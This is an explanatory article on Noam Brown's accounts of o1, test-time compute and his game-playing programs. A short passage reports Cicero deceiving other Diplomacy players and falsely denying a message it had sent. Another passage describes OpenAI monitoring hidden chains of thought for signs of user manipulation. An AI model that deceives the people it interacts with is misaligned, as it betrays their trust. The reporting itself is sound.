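# Noam Brown's public explanations of o1 and test-time compute, 2024 to 2025

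## Noam Brown's work on games and the claim he drew from it

Noam Brown is an AI researcher at OpenAI. He became known for programs that beat professional poker players, and later helped develop o1, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that works through a problem at length before it answers. In talks and podcasts around that release, Brown argued that developers had spent years training bigger models on more data and had neglected the other main way to make AI more capable, which is to let a trained model compute for longer on each question. His evidence for this came at first from games.

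Before his doctorate Brown wrote trading algorithms commercially and then studied algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve, according to the biography attached to Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk at Microsoft. At Carnegie Mellon University he and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, built Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to defeat top humans at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Pluribus followed in 2019 and won at a table of six. At FAIR, the AI laboratory of Facebook's parent company Meta, Brown was lead research scientist for Cicero, which in 2022 reached human level in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in ordinary language. He was still at FAIR when he appeared on Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) in February of that year. By the autumn he was at OpenAI, and Stanford gave his subject in a seminar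 notice as multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models. (Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself.)

Brown made his case in public mainly on five occasions. The first was *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington's Allen School. The school's calendar dates it to 23 May 2024, almost four months before o1's release, though the school posted the video on 17 September, days after the release. The abstract covers poker, Go and Diplomacy, and only points ahead to uses in machine learning more broadly. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data, followed on 2 October. Brown gave a TED talk, *AI Won’t Plateau*, in San Francisco on 22 October and appeared on the podcast Unsupervised Learning on 6 December.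 Latent Space published a long interview with him, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, on 19 June 2025. He covered the same material in 2026 in slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs*, where he named the source of his best-known number.

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers can then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ilge Akkaya, Brown's colleague and co-guest on Sequoia Capital's podcast, compared it to the lines of working between an integral and its value. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought, and models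 of this kind are called reasoning models. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer one question, so a developer pays for it with every question but pays for training only once.

### The poker matches

In the early years of computer poker, research groups entered their programs in an annual competition, which by Brown's account turned into a contest of scaling up models. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group put its program Claudico up against four leading professionals over 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money as an incentive for the humans. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and players count their winnings in it.)

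Libratus won two years later, and Brown puts great weight on planning, or search, which means working out a move during play instead of relying only on a strategy computed beforehand. Search was an old idea in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and a program can analyse the current position without considering how the game reached it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) use an example with a coin in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* to explain why a program can't do this when cards are hidden.

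Player 1 sees how a coin landed and may sell it or play on. If she plays on, player 2 guesses the side. A correct guess costs player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns her a dollar. Selling is worth 50 cents to her on heads and minus 50 cents on tails. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Swapping the two sale prices changes his best strategy to three quarters heads and one quarter tails, although the guessing stage stays the same. The right way to play one part of the game depends on what the opponent could have earned in other parts, so a program cannot solve that part in isolation.

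Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve outright. Libratus dealt with this in two steps. Before the match, it solved a simplified game, or abstraction, which grouped similar hands and allowed only some bet sizes. It did this through a form of self-play. At each decision, it tallied how much better the other options would have done, then shifted towards those with the largest tallies. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

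From the third of the four betting rounds on, Libratus computed a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, and did so again after every bet by its opponent. As the coin example shows, a strategy computed this way may be easy to exploit from another part of the game. To prevent this, the calculation includes an imaginary opponent who can, with each hand she might hold, either play on or take a fixed payoff equal to what she could have won against the blueprint. If the new strategy would let her win more than that with any hand, she plays on with it, and the calculation has to adjust the strategy. Brown and Sandholm found that setting the payoff to an estimate of what she would win if both sides played well worked better in practice, though it gave up the strict guarantee.

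Recomputing also handled unexpected bets. Earlier programs rounded them, much like treating a $101 bid in an auction as $100. In a test on a smaller poker game, a strategy that relied on rounding could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent. Computing a reply to the actual bet cut this to 0.119.

In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalled that the team had no money to hire human players as testers and did not know whether professionals would find weaknesses in the program. Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. That result was nearly 24 big blinds per 100 hands better than Claudico's. Search does not account for all of the gain, because the group had also improved the algorithm that produced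 the blueprint.

### Twenty seconds and a factor of 100,000

At the TED event in October 2024, Brown summed up this history by saying that letting the program think for 20 seconds brought the same improvement as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. VentureBeat linked the figure to Libratus and described it in a headline as 100,000 times more data.

The 2026 course slides attribute the chart behind the claim to a "medium-sized poker game" in Brown's 2017 paper with Sandholm. Nobody could have run the comparison on Libratus. Training that program took 3 million core hours and cost about $100,000, according to *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for Brown's doctoral thesis. A hundred thousand times as much training would have taken 300 billion core hours and cost about $10 billion.

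Brown and Sandholm ran their scaling tests on cut-down versions of hold'em. They used turn hold'em, which stops after three betting rounds, and a small and a large variant of flop hold'em, which stops after two. For each game, they made increasingly fine blueprints by sorting the possible card situations into 200, 2,000, and then 20,000 or 30,000 groups. They measured exploitability with and without re-solving after the last card. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect counter-strategy than ideal play would.

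| Game | Blueprint alone, 200 groups | Blueprint alone, finest version | 200 groups plus re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.69 | 9.128 (30,000 groups) | 9.560 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.41 (30,000 groups) | 49.13 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 113.3 |

*Exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The last column uses the variant of re-solving that did best from 200 groups.*

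In the two flop games, re-solving from the crudest blueprint performed nearly as well as using a blueprint with 150 times as many groups. This gain is large, but only about a thousandth of the one Brown cites.

Turn hold'em comes closer. The crude blueprint with re-solving beat the finest blueprint by a factor of three, so the equivalent blueprint would be finer than any tested. A straight line through the three blueprint results on logarithmic axes, extended to 113.3, gives roughly 33 million groups, about 165,000 times the original 200. Brown may have got his figure in a similar way. But the line rests on only three points and has to bend, because a blueprint that treated every card situation separately would have almost no exploitability left. Turn hold'em has only 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets, 276,000 times 200. For this game, the published results establish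 only that the equivalence is more than 100-fold and less than 276,000-fold.

The claim goes beyond the experiments in other ways too. Brown and Sandholm do not report whether the program thought for 20 seconds or some other time in these tests. They varied how finely the blueprint distinguished cards, which is a fair stand-in for model size, but they did not report a similar series in which training grew 100,000 times longer. Exploitability also measures performance against a perfect opponent, which can differ from performance against the people in a match. The chart on the slides may use data that the two never published, but nobody can derive the 100,000-fold figure from the paper alone.

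One result in the paper shows that more computation does not always help. The most obvious way to re-solve is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, this raised exploitability from 41 to 397, so the program would have done far better without re-solving. Extra computation helped when the method for using it suited the game.

Brown's later programs support the direction of the claim, if not its size. Pluribus cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores, compared with 1,200 for Libratus, yet it beat professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker. Brown's group built another strong program, Modicum, with a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Both programs used better search, but they also used better training algorithms, so search alone doesn't explain their lower computing requirements. In one toy problem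 in the thesis slides, changing how the program weighs its early mistakes cuts the training needed from 471,407 rounds to 970.

On Latent Space, Brown gave a range with the TED figure as its upper end. He said that across poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy, thinking before acting helped as much as using a model "a thousand to a hundred thousand times bigger".

### From games to language models

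Brown had drawn the lesson for language models while still at FAIR. Researchers were scaling up training, he told Imbue in February 2023, while the computation spent on each answer stayed fixed, and a general way of using more of it could bring "huge, huge gains". Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

1. In games, computation during play brought gains that extra training could not match at a bearable price.
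2. Language models were spending little computation on each answer.
3. There is a general method by which a language model can turn more computation into better answers.
4. The gains would be on something like the scale seen in games.

The evidence from games is good even without the 100,000 figure. Apart from poker, Brown's standard example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans when it had to move instantly.

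He was broadly right about language models as well. According to figures in Brown's course slides, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny. Before o1, researchers had already found some ways to improve answers by using more computation. In 2022 they showed that prompting a model to write out its steps could help. Google's mathematics model Minerva rose from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems when its developers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, but this gain levelled off before 100 samples.

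The central question is whether a general method existed, and the games offer little support for one, as Brown himself said. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, but this method does not work in poker. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, attributes the failure to the lack of a well-defined value for positions with hidden information. The thesis slides illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best mixture is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Against an opponent who plays that mixture, each move is worth exactly zero, so a search that looks one move ahead and then consults a table of values has no basis for choosing the right mixture over any other. A player who settles on 80% rock,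 with the rest split evenly, loses an average of 0.6 points a round to an opponent who notices.

Brown and his colleagues found ways round this for poker. Their program ReBeL treats the players' probabilities for each hidden hand as the position and searches over those. Two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations, but Brown told Latent Space that with the 40 concealed pieces in the board game Stratego, the number approaches 40 factorial and the poker methods stop working. Each new game had needed its own way of thinking longer, which gives little reason to expect one method to work for mathematics, programming and everything else people ask of a language model.

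OpenAI's o1 model bore out the premise. Brown arrived at OpenAI with the idea that ChatGPT answered without thinking first, and he and others discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes or try another approach. He said on the Sequoia podcast that they eventually decided to try having the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and the abilities they had hoped to build in appeared almost by themselves. OpenAI's published performance curve for o1 is direct evidence about language models, which no poker result could be.

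Libratus's search and a reasoning model's thinking are also less alike than the word "thinking" suggests. Libratus ran a separate algorithm over an exact model of the rules, in which every line of play ended in a known sum of money. A reasoning model writes text, and for most questions it has no exact rules for checking whether that text has led to a good answer. Longer thinking should help where a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to produce, a condition that Brown calls the generator-verifier gap. The games provide no evidence for the remaining premise, that language models would gain as much as game programs did. An equivalence measured in groups of poker hands cannot be converted into the size of a language model. The poker story is best read as Brown's reason for looking for similar gains in language models, and he was closer to right than researchers who expected pretraining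 alone to be enough.

### Where self-play stops working

Brown has been careful about extending the comparison with AlphaGo to self-play. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on human games, then added search during play, and used self-play to improve it further. On Latent Space, Brown compared pretraining to the training on human games and reasoning models to the search. He said many people now see self-play as the next step for language models and perhaps the last one before superintelligence. The idea is more tempting because AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, without human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo.

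Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. In such games, self-play converges on a minimax equilibrium, a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time. In poker, it means a balance of bluffs and honest bets that no opponent can exploit, though it wins less from weak players than a strategy aimed at their mistakes. For Go or chess, a developer wants an unbeatable strategy.

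Mathematics has no opponent, so being unbeatable cannot be the objective. One model could set problems for another and win when the solver fails, but Brown objects that the setter could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That task is hard for a language model and teaches it nothing anyone wants it to know. Someone therefore has to decide which problems are worthwhile, because the structure of the game no longer determines that. Asked what the objective should be instead, Brown said only that many people were thinking about it.

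This warning is narrower than it may sound, because a method can work outside two-player zero-sum games even though the guarantee fails there. According to Brown's thesis slides on Pluribus, an equilibrium with six players is infeasible to compute and might not be worth playing, but the same algorithms did well in practice. Learning without human data also has a mixed record. Brown told The Transcript Desk that AlphaZero's approach did not work out very well on the video game StarCraft, where a player has vastly more possible actions, and that human data had been extremely important for language models.

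Brown ran into the limits of self-play himself when he worked on Diplomacy. He first approached it as he had poker, by computing an equilibrium, but this did not work well in a game where players also need each other's help. A good player has to adapt to how the others play, much as one would speak French among French speakers. Cicero therefore used a planner that modelled the other players and chose concrete moves, and a language model that wrote messages to fit those moves. Brown's *CICERO* (2024), the abstract of a Harvard talk, describes the program as combining language with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero ranked among the top 10% of human players.

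Brown recalled on Latent Space that many AI safety researchers liked Cicero's design because it was controllable. Its messages followed from definite planned actions that a developer could inspect, and some researchers thought this a promising route to safer systems. The podcast No Priors, however, introduced Cicero as a program that can "lie, scheme, build trust, pass as human". *AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park and colleagues, gives an example from play. Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone entered those waters. Brown described a cruder falsehood, in which Cicero denied sending a message that was still on the screen and accused the other player of lying. He attributed this to the weak language models of the time. A developer could read Cicero's plan even while the program was misleading another player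 about it.

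## What he meant by reasoning, and which problems gain from longer thinking

On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Brown defined reasoning problems as those where it helps to consider more options and think for longer, and added that other researchers define reasoning differently. His example was Sudoku, which someone with enough time could solve by trying one possibility after another, because a correct grid is easy to recognise. Nobody can work out the capital of Bhutan that way, even in two years. The two examples differ in their generator-verifier gap, which is how much harder it is to produce a correct solution than to recognise one. Sudoku has a large gap and the Bhutan question has none, and Brown places all problems on a spectrum between the two.

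Some problems fit the definition even though their answers are no easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes as much work as finding it. Time still helps there, since anyone does better by writing out the carries than by answering at once. The gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and checking it explains one particular benefit of time, which is that a solver can try something, see that it fails and try something else. The size of the gap also depends on the tools available. Wei points out that an answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to check. For some tasks, checking is harder than finding an answer. A person can propose a new diet in a moment, but finding out whether it works takes years.

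### Many attempts, with and without a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, and a perfect checker picks out any correct one. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is about 99%.

Real models show the same effect, though the gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown (a different researcher from Noam Brown), Juravsky and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 128 problems from the competition mathematics benchmark MATH. With 100 attempts per problem, the model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts to 98.44%, all but two. The last gains come slowly because the model has a tiny chance of success on the hardest problems. If every problem had offered the same chance, far fewer attempts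 would have been enough.

Without a checker, a developer can take the most common answer, the method behind the Minerva result in Brown's slides. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports that 64 samples were enough to reach 97% of the MATH accuracy achieved with much larger numbers. For the Llama model, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the score only from 40.50% to 41.41%, even with the better of voting and learned scoring models. The attempts nearly always included a correct answer, but both methods often failed to select it.

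A vote among many attempts settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so voting helps only on problems where that answer is right. A bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows how quickly a vote settles as attempts are added. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 9% of the time on the earlier problem with a 1% success rate, the chance that a vote among N attempts picks the right answer is below e^(−N(√0.09 − √0.01)²), which is e^(−0.04N). This bound is 1.8% for 100 attempts and about two in a billion for 500. With a perfect checker, the same increase in attempts raises the chance of success from 63% to 99%.

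Most real checkers are imperfect. A checker that sometimes rejects correct answers does little harm, because the model can keep trying. Accepting wrong answers is worse, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains, because more attempts don't help tell them apart from correct ones. If the checker in the example accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Using a panel of AI judges instead does not solve this problem either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns developers not to assume that a majority of judges will converge on the truth, and advises them to remeasure a checker's error rate whenever the model producing the answers changes.

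OpenAI's own results show how much a good checker helps. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, describes how a version of o1 with extra training in programming did on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The rules allow 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of the model's attempts at random would have scored 156 points on average, and OpenAI's selection method raised this to 213. When OpenAI let the model submit 10,000 programs per problem to the contest's grader, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

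### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A model cannot use one independent attempt to improve another, but within a single chain of thought it can build on its earlier steps or abandon them, so it can do some of the checking itself. In its post, OpenAI attributes this ability to reinforcement learning on chains of thought, through which o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one was not working.

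Hunter Lightman, another colleague who joined Brown on Sequoia Capital's podcast, had worked for years on getting language models to do mathematics. Because these models produce text one small piece at a time, he had not expected to see one reconsider its own reasoning. Then a model trained with the new method outscored all the team's specialized mathematics systems. Lightman read its chains of thought and saw that when it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and looked for another approach, which the team called backtracking.

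Brown attributed such abilities to longer thinking, whereas OpenAI's post attributes them to the training. The two accounts are compatible, since training can reward a correction only if the model thinks long enough to make one. But the post includes no experiment that separates the effect of longer chains of thought from that of the rewards.

OpenAI did not say which problems it trained on, how it scored the chains of thought or how much computation it used. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested an early version of o1 and had to rely on the company's general description. The number of tokens (short pieces of text) in each chain was available, but the text was not. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, concludes that o1 searches within the text it writes, without a separate search algorithm like AlphaGo's.

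OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought and kept the original hidden. When asked, Brown said he didn't think this had been contentious inside the company. He said that sharing the thinking process carried many risks, and compared hiding it to keeping a leading model's weights private (the weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model).

OpenAI also hid the chain of thought because it wanted to monitor it for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user. Monitoring works only if the model is free to write what it is actually thinking, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also mentioned competitive advantage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean stopping rivals from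 training their own models on o1's reasoning. Brown's comparison with weights fits that motive well, since a competitor could use either the weights or the chain of thought to reproduce expensive work, but it has little to do with monitoring. Willison objected that customers were paying for reasoning tokens they could not inspect. The policy also meant that outsiders could check the claims about backtracking only against the few full examples OpenAI published.

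### A threshold of base ability

Brown often explains reasoning models with System 1 and System 2, psychologists' labels for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When Latent Space asked him where the analogy breaks down, he said that a model needs a certain level of System 1 ability before it can benefit from System 2. He thought training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to reason would have achieved almost nothing. He then partly took back the idea that this was a flaw in the analogy, because animals have the same limitation, and a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it.

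Brown said he had not measured where the threshold lies. His evidence was that asking models to write out their steps had helped larger models but not very small ones.

*Large Language Monkeys* gives a rough idea of where a threshold might lie, though its experiments used many separate attempts, not one long chain of thought. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Yet a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of the largest GPT-2, improved from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, since the grading checked only the final answer. Even so, the results count against a single threshold for every task. The researchers suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training,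 so its failure on CodeContests would have more to do with missing knowledge than with size.

There may be no sharp threshold. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and one that succeeds once in a million needs about 690,000. A steady decline in the success rate therefore looks like a sharp threshold to anyone with a fixed budget.

Brown came close to this view in a 2026 conversation with François Chaubard, which The Transcript Desk published as an edited transcript. Chaubard argued that a model trained only on bubble sort, a slow method of sorting a list, would never discover the much faster merge sort by thinking. Brown agreed that this was true of a model that knew nothing else. But he replied that if training on varied data gives a model any chance of finding merge sort, it will eventually do so, as even monkeys at typewriters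 would, and the gain in speed will be easy to recognise. Better training makes the search short enough to be practical by directing the attempts towards promising ideas.

Whether a problem counts as a reasoning problem may depend partly on the model. Brown told Latent Space that GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of thought, played noughts and crosses reasonably well but made mistakes, and that perfect play seemed to require System 2. He acknowledged that a later model might play perfectly by intuition, and the game would then no longer gain from longer thinking.

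### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate, whereas Brown's examples suggest that at worst it doesn't help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which this happens. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its chains of thought went from the irrelevant details to the simple answer and then back to the details. When the irrelevant material was computer code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget.

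The same researchers tried logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some possibilities, as in Sudoku, so longer thinking ought to help. When each model answered the same puzzle five times, the longer answers tended to be less accurate. This does not prove that length caused the errors, because a model that makes a mistake may write more as a result. The team also ran a fairer test of Brown's claim by setting the reasoning budget itself. Several models, including Opus 4, did better on the puzzles with a larger budget, which supports his claim.

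The fruit question is harder to reconcile with his account, because the decline also appeared there when the researchers controlled the budget. But Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that a model of that generation could fail to stop after it had the answer.

### Tasks without an easy check

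Reinforcement learning works by rewarding good answers, so a reasoning model needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones during training as well as in use. Many researchers concluded that the method would work for mathematics and programming and not much else. Jason Wei, who worked on o1, uses the term "verifier's law" for the general idea that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He argues that training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when a check is quick, can be run on many answers at once, closely tracks real quality, and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

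The first results for o1 fit this pattern. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without such reasoning, people preferred an early version of o1 by a wide margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. Brown told Sequoia Capital that science and mathematics gained because their problems tend to be easier to verify than to solve. Asked what it would take for o1 to become great at the humanities, he said only that making the model generally useful would take more work.

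But ease of checking cannot fully explain which problems gain from longer thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, o1 scored 92.8% in physics compared with GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology compared with GPT-4o's 61.6%. Answers are equally easy to check in both subjects. Perhaps more of the biology questions depend on knowing a fact, like the one about Bhutan.

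By June 2025 Brown had a more direct reply to the objection. He told Latent Space that he was surprised to keep hearing it, because OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. No simple test defines the best report, yet the tool did extremely well, which he called an "existence proof" that such models can succeed where rewards are harder to verify. A host suggested that a report might look good but contain only so-so information. Brown answered that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that where they can't, progress hardly matters.

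The published evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* states that experts judged the tool to have automated hours of difficult manual work, and that it averaged 67% on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, where the previous best was 64%. But GAIA scores answers to set questions, not the quality of a report. Buntz (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches “Deep Research,” an agent to automate complex online research tasks* that in OpenAI's internal tests on expert tasks, the tool passed nearly 20% of the simpler queries and struggled more with the economically valuable ones. Some outside professionals were still impressed. An antitrust lawyer told the newsletter that published *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* that they would use it professionally.

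Popularity and favourable reviews show that people found the reports useful. They are weaker evidence of accuracy because, as Wei notes, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. They also don't show how Deep Research acquired its skill. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks, and a browsing task can have a short answer that is easy to check. If many of the training tasks were like that, the reports show that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. That would be enough to support Brown's claim that models can succeed at tasks whose results are hard to check, but it would not show that developers can train models directly on those tasks.

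OpenAI offered stronger evidence a month later, when an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. In a thread quoted by Willison, Brown credited new general-purpose techniques that made language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks". He and his teammates Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu said on Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that three former medallists had graded each proof and agreed unanimously. On the sixth problem, the model used a great deal of computation and then responded that it had no answer, whereas earlier models would often have given a convincing but false one.

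A simple program cannot easily mark a proof of this kind, but experts can agree on whether it is right. The team accepted this in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, where one member said readers would disagree more about poetry. The result therefore extends the method from answers a program can check to answers experts can check, but it does not show whether the method works for matters of taste. Brown and his colleagues did not disclose the techniques, and The Decoder reported that outside experts questioned how far the result would generalise.

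Independent research has found gains from longer thinking outside mathematics and programming, though still on questions with definite answers. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model for understanding sound did much worse as its reasoning grew longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning brought no clear benefit from length. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer fixed this, though accuracy peaked at 77.1% with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, or a sentence or two.

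OpenAI still regarded the wider problem as unsolved in the spring of 2026. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" from reinforcement learning in more general fields, but called applying it there a research challenge. He saw the same difficulty in mathematics, where a problem that takes a year may have a clear test of success at the end but no easy way to judge the first day's work.

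## Test-time compute as a second way to scale, and its limits

Brown told Sequoia Capital in October 2024 that o1 mattered mainly for what it meant for the future, rather than for what it could already do. Many people feared that AI was "hitting a wall" because pretraining was becoming so expensive and developers might run out of data. Longer thinking gave developers another dimension to scale, "so far pretty untapped". He concluded that the ceiling was "a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated".

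Brown was worried about cost before o1. On Latent Space, he recalled discussing it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Brown thought a quadrillion dollars of training might produce superintelligence, but that developers would reach the limit of what they could afford long before then unless models learned to reason. He expected reasoning to take many years to work out. Sutskever thought it might not be so hard, and Brown now says his own estimate was wrong. Many of their colleagues wanted reasoning because they expected to run short of data before computing power, and so were looking for algorithms that learned more from the same data.

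### Equal gains, equal multiples

The evidence that longer thinking predictably improves accuracy is a pair of scatter plots in OpenAI's post announcing o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, when it gives one answer to each problem. The left plot shows accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the right plot shows it against test-time compute. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

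The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a plot means that accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that each covers a factor of about 100. On the right plot, o1's accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over that range, or 30 points per tenfold increase. If 20% accuracy takes one unit of compute per problem, then 50% takes 10 units and 80% takes 100, so the second 30-point gain needs ten times as much extra compute as the first.

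ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* interprets the chart the same way. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for language models. In its own test on 400 of the puzzles, o1 took 70 hours because of the extra thinking, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

Brown did not dispute these limits. He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that a model with unlimited time could try every possible formal proof until it found the right one, and that thinking for longer clearly brings diminishing returns. His claim about a higher ceiling holds as long as people will pay for several more multiples of test-time compute.

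### From three minutes to three weeks

On Latent Space, Brown said he expected models to go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks, which is an increase of about 10,000-fold overall.

| Thinking time | Multiple of the previous row | Cost, if three minutes cost 10 cents | Runs in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | – | $0.10 | 175,200 |
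| 3 hours | 60 | $6 | 2,920 |
| 3 days | 24 | $144 | 122 |
| 3 weeks | 7 | about $1,000 | 17 |

*The 10 cents is an illustration, and the table assumes that cost rises in proportion to time.*

At o1's rate of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, four tenfold increases would add 120 points, but the exam's maximum score is 100. The benefit of three weeks' thinking would have to come on much harder problems, and the AIME chart doesn't show how much scores on those would rise with more compute.

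Brown named two limits. One is cost, since people will spend only so much on an answer. The other is wall-clock time, the time that passes while a computation runs. Researchers improve a model by trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. They can do this about 2,900 times a year when a run takes three hours, but only 17 times when it takes three weeks. Even a laboratory that runs a hundred three-week experiments side by side can learn from one batch before designing the next only 17 times a year. Brown called this the strongest case for long timelines, the view that the most powerful AI is still far off. He thought it would matter more in some fields than in others. For example, nobody can quickly find out whether a drug extends human life, even if a fast model proposed it.

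Brown's course slides describe a chain of thought as inherently serial, because each step depends on those before it. Sampling many answers at once from copies of a model takes less time but uses compute less efficiently. Researchers can also learn from shorter runs and extrapolate, so 17 is only a lower bound on what they can learn in a year.

### Whether thinking is getting cheaper

Brown's reply on cost is that newer models do more with the same test-time compute, which he called "a very underappreciated point". OpenAI's published charts support him. Ord reads them as showing that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on benchmarks in software engineering and science. Much of o3's improvement over its predecessors therefore did not come from thinking for longer.

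But a threefold saving is only about half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and Brown's sequence has four tenfold steps. The saving also required more training, since o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued against the excitement in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The o1 chart has a logarithmic scale on its horizontal axis, so a straight line means that equal gains in performance require exponentially more compute. Charts usually put the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. Ord notes that needing exponentially more compute is typical of brute force. The repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* also produce a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% when plotted this way, so the shape of the o1 chart cannot show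 that o1 does better than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI probably would not have needed so long to develop it.

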